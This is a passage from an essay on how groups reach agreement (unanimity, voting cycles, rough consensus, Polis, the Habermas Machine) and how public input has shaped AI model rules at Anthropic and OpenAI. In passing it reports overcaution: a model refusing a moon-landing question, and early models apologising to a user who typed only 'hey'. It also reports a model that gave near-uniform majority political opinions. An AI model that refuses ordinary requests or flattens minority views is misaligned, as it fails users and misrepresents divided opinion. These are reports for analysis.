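Decision costs rise steeply as the threshold nears unanimity because members can hold out. At a low threshold, if one member demands too much, the others can get the vote they need from somebody else. Under unanimity they need everyone, so each member can demand the whole benefit of the agreement in return for consenting. Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn people to gain the most from such bargaining, and they expect most agreements in large groups to fail.

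They recommend different rules for different decisions. A person who could lose a lot, such as a landowner whose property rights are at stake, will want near-unanimity, while a lower threshold makes sense for most ordinary public services. The size of the possible loss, as well as the difficulty of undoing it, is therefore a reason to require wider agreement for building superintelligence than for revising a chatbot's rules.

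Buchanan and Tullock note, however, that unanimity fully protects a person only if it applies to private actions as well as public ones. One of their examples of a private harm is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry. If the town can act only by unanimous vote, the factory's owner can block any attempt to stop the smoke. Likewise, requiring near-unanimity before a government restricts AI protects people from bad regulation but not from anything developers do in the meantime.

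Some political theorists deny that high thresholds protect minorities in general, because a high threshold helps a minority that likes the default but does nothing for one that the default harms. Under majority rule, a losing group can hope to win over a few members of the winning side and reverse the decision later.

### When a group has no favourite

Majorities can be so unstable that a group has no favourite at all. Suppose three members of a committee are choosing between a pause in frontier AI development, a licensing system and no new rules:

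- Ana prefers a pause to licensing, and licensing to no new rules.
- Ben prefers licensing to no new rules, and no new rules to a pause.
- Chloe prefers no new rules to a pause, and a pause to licensing, because she thinks licences would mainly protect the largest companies.

Suppose a committee of three, Ana, Ben and Chloe, must choose between a pause, licensing and no new rules. Ana and Chloe prefer a pause to licensing, Ana and Ben prefer licensing to no new rules, and Ben and Chloe prefer no new rules to a pause. Whatever the committee chooses, two of its three members would prefer another option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* traces this "paradox of voting" to Condorcet in 1785.

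The chair of this committee can make any option win by saving it for the last vote. If the members first vote between a pause and licensing, the pause wins and then loses to no new rules. If they first vote between licensing and no new rules, licensing wins and then loses to a pause. Requiring unanimity would stop the cycle, but only because no proposal could replace the default.

Discussion sometimes helps. If Chloe came to see licensing as a halfway point between the other two options and moved it up to second place, licensing would beat both of them by two votes to one, even though her first choice would still be no new rules. The members can want different things and still reach a stable result, as long as they see the options as points on the same scale.

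### Rough consensus in standards bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, makes decisions by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. It has no formal members, so it can't say who would be entitled to vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that the chair of a working group should look for unanswered objections rather than count supporters. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with a proposal, somebody will always say no, so it is better to ask whether anyone can't live with it, and why. The group then has to deal with each objection, either by changing the proposal or by explaining why the problem is worth accepting. The objector may remain unhappy, but can appeal.

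Resnick gives two extreme examples. In one, 100 people support a protocol and a few object that it will cause congestion on the network. Nobody answers the objection, so there is no consensus. In the other, a handful of experts choose a well-tested algorithm after considering one member's more elegant alternative. That member then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues from his company, to write in support of his alternative. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, so there is rough consensus despite 100 objections. Resnick also doesn't count it as consensus when people give up from exhaustion, or when two sides each drop a valid objection to get their own proposal through.

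The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) combine this approach with voting. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's chair judges whether a draft has reached consensus. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. If there is doubt, the chair can treat a two-thirds vote as enough to advance the draft.

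The national standards bodies then vote on the draft. At least two thirds of the votes from countries participating in the committee must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without technical reasons. If only participating countries vote, with 21 in favour and 9 against, the draft fails despite having 70 per cent support, because more than a quarter of the votes are against. If two of the nine gave no technical reasons, their votes aren't counted, so 7 of the remaining 28 votes are against, which is exactly a quarter, and the draft passes. After a failure, the committee can revise the draft, publish it as a less authoritative Technical Specification or cancel the project.

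Either procedure would protect a consultation on AI from a company or campaign that recruits hundreds of supporters. But both work best when a specialist can tell whether somebody has answered an objection. Engineers can test whether a protocol causes congestion, but no test can settle the objection of a parent who doesn't want a chatbot discussing sex with a twelve-year-old. A chair who declared that objection "answered" would be overruling her. Rough consensus is more suitable for choosing a method of testing models, for example, than for deciding how much risk a society should accept. It also gives the chair much power, which would be a problem if the chair worked for an AI developer.

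### Polis

Polis, an online discussion tool first developed in 2012, uses a formula instead of a chair to find agreement. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Taiwan used it to help make its national policy on ride-sharing.

Nobody has time to vote on every statement in a large discussion, so Polis fills in the missing votes with estimates. It then places the participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and groups them by position. It uses only the votes, not the text of the statements.

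The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis scores a statement. For each group, it calculates

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

as an estimate of how likely a random member is to agree. It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. Adding 1 and 2 gives a group that hasn't voted an estimate of one half, and it stops a few early votes from producing an extreme score.

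Imagine a discussion with a group of 90 people and a group of 10, in which everybody votes on three statements.

| Statement | Agree in group of 90 | Agree in group of 10 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 2 | 83% | 82/92 × 3/12 = 0.223 |
| B | 63 | 7 | 70% | 64/92 × 8/12 = 0.464 |
| C | 46 | 10 | 56% | 47/92 × 11/12 = 0.468 |

Statement A is the most popular, but its score is less than half of B's because eight of the ten people in the small group don't agree with it. Most people in both groups support B. In an ordinary vote, the large group could have ignored the small one.

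Statement C shows a weakness of the formula. It scores slightly higher than B, although 14 fewer people support it and the large group is almost evenly split. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues point out in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026) that multiplying the groups' rates can reward such lopsided support. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. On that measure, B gets 70 per cent, C gets 51 and A gets 20.

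Blair and colleagues mainly criticise both platforms for relying on a single division into groups. People who agree about privacy may disagree about military AI, and a statement that the groups on Polis's map agree on may still divide people along some other line. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can change considerably with the choice of groups. This also leaves the scores open to manipulation. If ten people voted alike and Polis recognised them as a group, they could give almost any statement a low score.

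Blair and colleagues propose an alternative without fixed groups. To score a statement about privacy, for example, it goes through the other statements, divides the participants into those who approve of each one and those who don't, and checks how much support the privacy statement has on both sides. The score is the average over all these divisions. In tests on data from French presidential elections and Polis discussions, scores of this type were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own.

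### The Recursive Public experiment

In 2023 the think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute used Polis to ask roughly a thousand people how to govern AI. OpenAI funded the project as one of ten experiments in democratic input. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that agreement varied greatly across the project's three exercises. An international group proposed priorities for AI governance. A youth group and a group in Taiwan each discussed what principles AI should follow on subjects that involve both human rights and local culture, and whether its answers should depend on where people use it.

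| Group | Participants | Statements | At least 70% agreed | At least 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 528 | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Taiwan | 212 | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |
| Youth | 327 | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |

Vague wording probably explains part of the gap between the international group and the young people. In the international exercise, 77 people agreed and 3 disagreed that people need education about the benefits and limitations of generative AI. The vote was 83 to 4 in favor of involving civil society, academia, industry and open-source developers in global regulation. Few people would probably object to either statement, because neither requires anyone to give anything up. The young people, by contrast, were voting on whether ChatGPT should obey the laws of a country that doesn't respect human rights.

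Recruitment probably affects the level of agreement too. The organisers found the international participants through social media, professional contacts and newsletters, including one for effective altruists in London. About half lived in the UK, about half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65 per cent were men. People who read the same newsletters may already agree on a lot. The young people came from a global network, so they may have had less in common.

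The results from Taiwan help to separate these explanations. The Taiwanese and youth groups considered the same question, but 57 per cent of statements reached 70 per cent agreement in one group and 4 per cent did in the other. The question alone can't explain that difference. But each group wrote many of its own statements, so the difference could come from the people, their statements or both. To isolate the effect of wording, the organisers would have needed to put general and specific statements to the same people, which they didn't do systematically.

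The way agreement was counted exaggerates the contrast. The figure of 2 out of 51 apparently leaves out statements that most of the young people rejected. In the Polis vote on whether ChatGPT's answers on women's rights should differ by country, 207 disagreed and 55 agreed. Having 79 per cent on the same side is also a form of agreement. In the international exercise, some statements received very few votes. If opinion on a statement is evenly split and only five people vote, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least four of them will agree with it. For one of their analyses, Devine and colleagues applied a stricter test, keeping only statements with more than five votes and at least 75 per cent on one side, whether for or against. That left 250 of the 389 statements, or 64 per cent, so agreement was still common but less overwhelming than the headline figure suggests.

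### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only choose among statements that somebody has thought to write. The Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes new ones that are meant to express a group's common ground. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
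2. A language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32, which combine the members' opinions in different ways.
3. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting procedure that can usually find a winner even when majorities go round in a circle, and shows the group the best drafts.
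5. The members rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system produces revised statements that take account of the criticisms. The members rank these too, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Each question took about 15 minutes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the experiment ran in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents. It describes the whole sample as representative, but Tessler and colleagues say this only of a replication. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if the two were equally good, so the machine's advantage in quality was modest. Its advantage in speed was much larger, as it took seconds and the human mediators took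 several minutes.

Groups were less divided after the process, so participants apparently changed some of their opinions rather than merely finding words that covered them all. The machine's initial statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the criticisms gave minority opinions more than their share. This may be an advantage in seeking consensus, which fails if a substantial group still objects, though it would be a defect in a system for counting votes.

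The DeepMind team tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people liked. So whoever chooses the voting method has considerable influence over the result. An earlier version from 2022 combined people's predicted scores for each statement in several ways, from weighting everybody equally to considering only the person who disliked it most. Such scores reward people who exaggerate how strongly they feel. Rankings reduce this problem because they record the order of a person's preferences but not their strength.

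The experiment used Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old, but Tessler and colleagues note that developers could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots. The harder problems concern the people who would use it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This reluctance would do more harm in a discussion about AI than in one about parks, because the people most likely to object would stay away and the remaining participants would find it easier to agree.

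Low and colleagues also point out that a faster mediator does not give participants more time. Participants still have to write their opinions, read the drafts and come back for the next round. Trust is another problem, because participants can see the final statement but not how the model produced it. Tessler and colleagues want developers to build principles of fairness into such systems and keep checking that the systems follow them.

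*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a more basic objection from Volpe (2025). Volpe thinks that Habermas never meant people to organise a discussion around reaching consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may undermine people's freedom to reason with one another. This objection has some force against the Habermas Machine, because participants write to the machine, which reconciles their opinions, and never have to answer one another directly. The reduction in disagreement suggests that they learned something from the process anyway, but a group that needs to keep working together may want to argue the issue out as well as receive a shared statement.

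Easier mediation should also affect which decision rule a group chooses. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that if reaching agreement took almost no effort, a rational person would always want unanimity. A machine that drafts an acceptable statement in seconds reduces that effort, so groups that use one might be able to set a higher threshold for agreement. But the machine only makes acceptable wording easier to find. The participants in the experiment weren't making a binding decision and had nothing to gain by holding out. An AI company negotiating over a limit on its next model would have a great deal to gain by holding out, however good the drafting.

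### Several statements instead of one

Fish and colleagues developed another approach, *generative social choice*, which turns people's free-form opinions into a short list of statements, or *slate*, that represents them proportionally. Participants don't all have to endorse the same statement. A language model can write the statements and predict who would agree with each. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) describes the underlying problem as choosing a slate of a fixed size that fairly represents all the participants' attitudes.

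With 100 participants and a slate of ten statements, each statement should represent about ten people. In the Polis example, the group of 10 would therefore get one statement and the group of 90 would get nine, which could reflect disagreements within the larger group. No statement would have to appeal to both groups.

A proportional slate of statements gives a more accurate picture of a divided public than a single compromise does, but somebody still has to decide what to do. If a slate has nine statements in favor of a chatbot discussing a subject with teenagers and one in favor of it refusing, it records the disagreement without settling it. Slates are probably most useful before a decision, to make sure the people drafting a rule have seen every sizeable body of opinion.

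### Agreement on wording and agreement on trade-offs

People can support the same sentence while wanting very different things. For example, when Anthis and colleagues tested AI delegates on simulated people, the delegates agreed at once on written rules for AI swarms (large groups of AI agents working together), but not on how to divide a budget. The simulated people were easily satisfied with proposals such as having a human approve high-stakes actions.

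One of the budgets, on AI and privacy, had four priorities: consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data. Almost anybody could sign a statement in favour of all four, but the statement wouldn't show how differently the signers would divide the money. If one person wanted to spend 70 per cent on limiting surveillance and 10 per cent on each of the others, and another wanted to spend 70 per cent on consent and 10 per cent on each of the others, they would have to move 60 per cent of the money to turn one budget into the other.

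Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, because language models tend to be agreeable. But the young people in the Recursive Public experiment did something similar. They agreed, by 144 votes to 106, that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' traditions, but rejected, by 207 to 55, the idea that ChatGPT's answers on women's rights should vary by country. Since there were 327 participants, at least 24 must have taken both positions. They may have had a consistent view, such as letting traditions influence advice about food and holidays but not about rights. But a developer who read only the first result might build something that most of the group would reject.

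About 40 people in the Taiwanese group also met in person. Most agreed that AI companies shouldn't decide whether a model's output is biased, but they argued at length about who should have the final say. Devine and colleagues conclude that the public broadly agrees on general questions about AI but may disagree on narrower decisions. They saw the same pattern in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write principles for a model.

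A system that rewards wide support can make the problem worse, since the easiest way to gain support is often to remove whatever people object to. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tried to guard against this. They asked 44 American university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic applicants over foreign ones. An AI model predicted how much support each draft would get from 90 people who had given interviews on these subjects, and the students with the most popular policies won $50. Statements with little content could have won, so the researchers also graded whether the students' work was specific enough to act on, gave reasons and acknowledged other points of view.

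Some students could listen to recordings of the interviewees explaining themselves, while the rest saw only how predicted support changed with each draft. Those who heard the recordings wrote statements that acknowledged other points of view significantly better. Ravi and colleagues don't report a similar gain in how specific the statements were. Understanding why people disagree seems to help writers take other views into account, but not necessarily to write more specific proposals.

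Organisers can get more definite answers by asking about amounts. Nearly everyone will agree that developers should test models thoroughly before release. Asking how many weeks a new medical model should wait for further safety tests makes people weigh the risk of harm against the patients who could benefit sooner. Suppose five people answer 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 weeks, and each prefers whatever is closest to their own answer. Six weeks would then beat any other number in a majority vote, so the group has a stable favourite even though its members disagree. Dividing a budget among four priorities is more difficult because a majority can nearly always find another division that its members prefer, and the group may keep switching between options without settling on one, like Ana, Ben and Chloe.

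## Writing public views into a model's rules

Even when a thousand people agree that a chatbot should be honest, a developer still has to decide which of their statements to use, turn them into something a model can learn from, and check what it learned. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this with members of the public, and company staff made many of the decisions.

### Collective Constitutional AI

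In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe this was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public in this way.

The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a list of written principles, or *constitution*. The chatbot gives two answers to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle. Another model learns from many such choices how to score answers, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that score well. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this method makes a model's values easier for the public to understand and debate than the older method does, which relies on opaque choices by paid raters.

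A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to resemble the US population in age, gender, income and geography. It did not track race, so it couldn't balance the sample by race. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in unfiltered pilots had submitted confused statements. That was a demanding filter in 2023, when 42 per cent of Americans in a March survey cited by Huang and colleagues had not heard of ChatGPT.

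Participants voted on one another's statements in Polis, the opinion-mapping tool. The organisers started them off with 21 examples, seven of which drew on the constitution Anthropic already used for Claude. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive or irrelevant, which left 275. Some removals were harder to justify. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's blog post announcing the experiment, cites a removed statement that people with criminal records should have restricted access to AI. A model can't restrict anyone's access by choosing better answers, so the statement didn't belong in the constitution. But it is an opinion about how to govern AI, and the format left no way to express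 it.

The researchers chose among the remaining statements using Polis's consensus score, which multiplies together the rates of agreement in each opinion group. Polis had sorted participants into two groups, which had 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. A statement needed a score of about 0.723, roughly what 85 per cent support in both groups would give (0.85 × 0.85). Support of 90 per cent in one group and 80 per cent in the other would fall just short, at 0.72. The median statement scored 0.70, so fewer than half passed.

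The researchers set the threshold by matching Anthropic's existing constitution. It contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They didn't know how training would work with a much longer document, and thought it more likely to succeed if the public constitution was similar to the original in length and density of ideas. This is a sensible engineering reason, but it means the number of ideas in the company's document determined how much agreement a public statement needed to be included.

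*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. If everyone in the group of 708 and 70 per cent of the group of 386 supported a statement, about 89 per cent of all participants would agree with it, but it would score 0.70 and fail. The smaller group therefore had considerable power to block statements, although people who were too few or too scattered to form a group had no such protection.

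Polis also excluded the questions on which people disagreed most. One participant wanted AI to put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another wanted it to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support across the groups, so the constitution included neither. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the model no guidance on conflicts between principles and left it to make the trade-offs.

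Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. After merging, an idea that many people had proposed counted no more than an idea from one person, and Anthropic says it isn't sure this was the right choice. Rewording could also change a statement's meaning. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but someone who wants a chatbot to be polite may not always want the politest possible answer, particularly when asking for criticism of an essay.

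### What the public constitution changed

The researchers trained two small models in the same way, except that one used the public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The two documents shared about half their concepts. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

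| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Public input therefore did not make the model less capable. Huang and colleagues call the gap in harmlessness barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference. The paper's text calls the measure harmlessness but its table calls it harmfulness, which leaves some doubt about which model did better. The difference is small either way. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point lead means raters prefer the leading model about 53 times in 100.

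The clearest improvement was in social bias. The researchers tested whether each model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine areas, with especially large gains on disability and physical appearance. The public's principle about disability may explain the gain in that area. The models also handled some sensitive questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained why scientists agree it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

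One reason the difference wasn't larger may be that much of a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the exact list of principles. *C3AI* (2025) describes earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to produce fairly harmless assistants, and specific principles helped mainly with finer points. Another possible reason is that the researchers trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called a probable mistake. If few of the prompts concern disability, a principle about disability has few chances to affect the model's training.

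None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to check, and according to *C3AI*, nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow particular principles. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much as possible of the Model Spec, its document on model behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes these as a way to track where a model departs from the written rules. A similar set for rules written by the public would let participants see whether the developer had done what they asked.

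The public model was a research project, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution as a result of this research. Anthropic also learned that a public body would need a lot of help from a developer. Early versions of both models apologised for harmful behaviour when a user typed only "hey", because the training rewarded harmlessness too heavily. Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the models without working closely with the people who invented the method.

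### OpenAI's grants and pilots

OpenAI began by funding outside teams. Its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, announced in May 2023, gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. One grant paid for Recursive Public, and another supported the work on generative social choice. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not be binding, at least for the time being, and the grants gave the public no formal power over a model. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build on the projects.

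OpenAI was also working with the Collective Intelligence Project on "alignment assemblies". OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a June 2023 pilot that ranked the risks of AI by how much they concerned the American public. The organisers hoped the ranking would influence how developers test models and decide when to release them.

Later pilots asked roughly 1,000 people to review proposed rules and model behaviour. OpenAI reports in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that some of what it learned led directly to changes in the spec, but that the pilots did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

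### The collective alignment study

OpenAI published its most detailed study, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. Around 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their opinions in their own language.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where reasonable people might want different answers. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices, but did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and its GPT-4o model wrote the fourth. Ranking answers is easier than commenting on a long policy document, and it shows what people want in a concrete case, but OpenAI chose the cases and wrote the options.

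OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is probably the share of pairs of answers that the person and the model put in the same order, since OpenAI's list of limitations refers to pairwise preferences. If so, they typically disagreed about one of the six pairs that four answers form, and ranking the answers at random would have produced 50 per cent agreement. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it read the Spec. The model might have agreed with participants fairly often without seeing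 the document. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, then a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The automated method could handle far more responses but missed things the researcher noticed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

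Staff then reviewed the proposals internally and accepted, deferred or rejected them. One accepted change concerned political persuasion. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, reproduces the old and new wording. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule keeps that condition but explicitly allows content for a broad audience whatever its subject, including a particular politician or party. A user can therefore ask for a leaflet supporting a named candidate, as long as it addresses voters in general.

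OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) says OpenAI put this off to do more research and product development first. According to OwnYourAI, the company already intended to allow such content eventually.

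Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI lists this as a limitation but doesn't explain it. The study's design suggests a reason. Participants ranked answers, and researchers wrote the rules afterwards, then kept revising them during internal review. The wording wasn't final until that review was nearly over, and showing it to participants would have required another round.

Leaving out that round made the results harder to interpret. If most participants prefer a blunt answer about homeopathy to a gentle one, a researcher might infer that the model should be blunt about pseudoscience in general. But participants may have liked the answer because it was shorter, or because the person asking was seriously ill and needed a clear warning. OpenAI concedes that the only way to be sure would be to ask people about the proposed rule and its effects.

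The study does not seem to have changed who controls the Model Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI said that any employee can propose changes and that staff from across the company approve the final text. It also said that public feedback had led to many changes since the first version, and that it was still investing in collective alignment.

### How Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic used a different procedure when it replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, along with three of their colleagues and "several Claude models". Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy.

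The new format would also make the 2023 experiment hard to repeat. The old constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one runs to 84 pages, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, and consists mostly of explanations. Anthropic made the change because it thinks a model that understands the reasons for its values will handle unfamiliar situations better. A thousand people can't easily vote on one paragraph of a long argument the way they can on a short statement such as "AI should not give advice". They could still judge difficult cases, as OpenAI's participants did, or a citizens' assembly could spend several weekends on a single chapter.

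Where Askell and colleagues can't be neutral, they aim for judgments that a broad range of the people affected could live with. This resembles the looser reading of Habermas's principle and has the same weakness, since a small team may be wrong about what everyone else could accept. Other people would find it hard to point out such a mistake, because the team wrote the document mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility.

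Anthropic has consulted many more people about AI in general. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview with a version of Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common hope, at 18.8 per cent, was to do better work by handing over routine tasks. The most common worry was unreliability, at 26.7 per cent, followed by effects on jobs and the economy, at 22.3 per cent.

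Like any survey of users, the interviews left out non-users, who were the more cautious group in Meta's forum. Claude also conducted the interviews and sorted the answers into categories, so a bias in the model could have affected both stages. Human researchers analysed the results and checked the quotations that Anthropic published.

People who write a model's rules can still learn from the interviews about consequences they might not have foreseen. A user in South Korea described talking to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult period in their relationship, and then losing the friend. That account is useful evidence for deciding how a chatbot should respond to a lonely user, but it doesn't settle the question. Respondents were answering questions such as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and rule writers can't tell from a wish for more time with one's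 family when a model should refuse a request.

Anthropic has discussed Claude's values more directly with fewer people. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company says only that it hopes the discussions "might inform" the constitution and Claude's training.

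At one meeting, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can serve as an outside conscience. This led Anthropic to experiment with giving Claude a tool it could use mid-task to receive a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Building the tool into Claude's decision-making greatly reduced misbehaviour on several internal tests, although Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. A few specialists may therefore have influenced Claude's behaviour more directly than 80,508 interviews did. This supports the argument that outsiders are worth consulting for their knowledge, but it adds little legitimacy, because Anthropic chose the specialists and they represented only themselves.

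### The charge of market research

One criticism of all these exercises is that they are market research under a more democratic name, because the company picks the questions, studies the answers and then does what it likes.

The criticism fits the 81,000 interviews best. Anthropic's researchers set the questions and goals for studies that use its interviewing tool, which the company introduced as a new step in understanding "the wants and needs of our users". Anthropic doesn't present the interviews as a vote, so the criticism is more a fair description of them than an accusation.

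It fits Collective Constitutional AI least well. Participants wrote most of the statements themselves, and a published formula chose among them, so Anthropic could not simply drop a popular statement it disliked at that stage. The researchers still made many decisions about moderating, merging and wording the statements, but they published the data and listed those decisions, so outsiders can check whether different choices would have produced a different constitution. The larger limitation is that the full public constitution governed only an experimental model.

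OpenAI's study falls somewhere in between. OpenAI also published its data, and the study led to changes in the Model Spec. Participants influenced how OpenAI expressed its principles, but none of the three outcomes described above shows them getting the company to do something it would otherwise have opposed. The change on political content clarified an existing rule, OpenAI already intended to allow erotica at some point, and it refused to allow tailored persuasion.

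OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping the final decision. Its reviewers considered risks that don't show up in people's rankings, such as mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably work out what a user intended. Participants had also judged each case in isolation, so they could support erotica without having to consider how to keep it away from children.

These are good reasons not to adopt survey results automatically. Tailored political persuasion is a clear example, because the people who would use it can't consent on behalf of the voters who would receive it. But the same problem is also a reason to doubt that OpenAI should decide alone. The company has customers who would pay for political content, and an elected legislature or a citizens' assembly could weigh the voters' interests at least as well.

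Anthropic's safety argument, made by Askell and colleagues, is that training may give a model harmful values without anybody noticing, including the model, so people must be able to correct it. If Anthropic, a business customer and a user want different things where safety is at stake, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Askell and colleagues acknowledge the danger that if a model always submits to its developer, its good behaviour depends on the developer's. They accept government regulation as a legitimate influence on the company's decisions.

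This is a strong argument for giving someone clear authority to stop or retrain a dangerous model. It is much less relevant to who should write the everyday rules. For example, Anthropic could keep the power to shut a model down while an outside body decided what the model tells a fifteen-year-old about dieting.

None of these reasons explains why participants shouldn't see the final wording, either. OpenAI could have sent its proposals back to the same 1,000 people and still kept its veto. If 300 of them had replied that a rule wasn't what they meant, the company would have known it had misread them. If most had approved a rule that OpenAI then rejected, the public could have judged the company's reasons.

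### One model, many values

A company that adopted every rule the public proposed would still have to deal with public disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of people would answer a moral question one way and 40 per cent the other. If training rewards a model for the answer most people prefer, the model may give the majority's answer every time and omit the minority's opinion.

Researchers have seen this happen. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers. One OpenAI model trained on human feedback expressed more than 99 per cent approval of Joe Biden when the country was divided about him. That model is now very old, but the AI delegates on Habermolt in 2026 also wrote suspiciously similar opinions for different people.

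Huang and colleagues used the same polling test on their two models. The model with the public constitution gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of real Americans than the other model's answers were, for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. This is probably because the public's principles on impartiality led it to decline to give an opinion more often. Both models' answers were slightly closer to those of liberals than of conservatives.

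The participants wanted an impartial chatbot, so one that doesn't give political opinions may be what they asked for, even if it scores lower on this test. But the result shows that training a model on rules from a representative sample doesn't make it representative of that sample's opinions, because the rules contain only what people agreed on.

One response is to let the model's behaviour vary. OpenAI accepts that no single set of defaults will suit everyone and suggests that future studies could help define several, each reflecting different values. Users can already change many defaults, such as the model's tone, but other rules are fixed for everyone. Such variation reduces how much people need to agree, since those who want different styles of conversation can each have their own.

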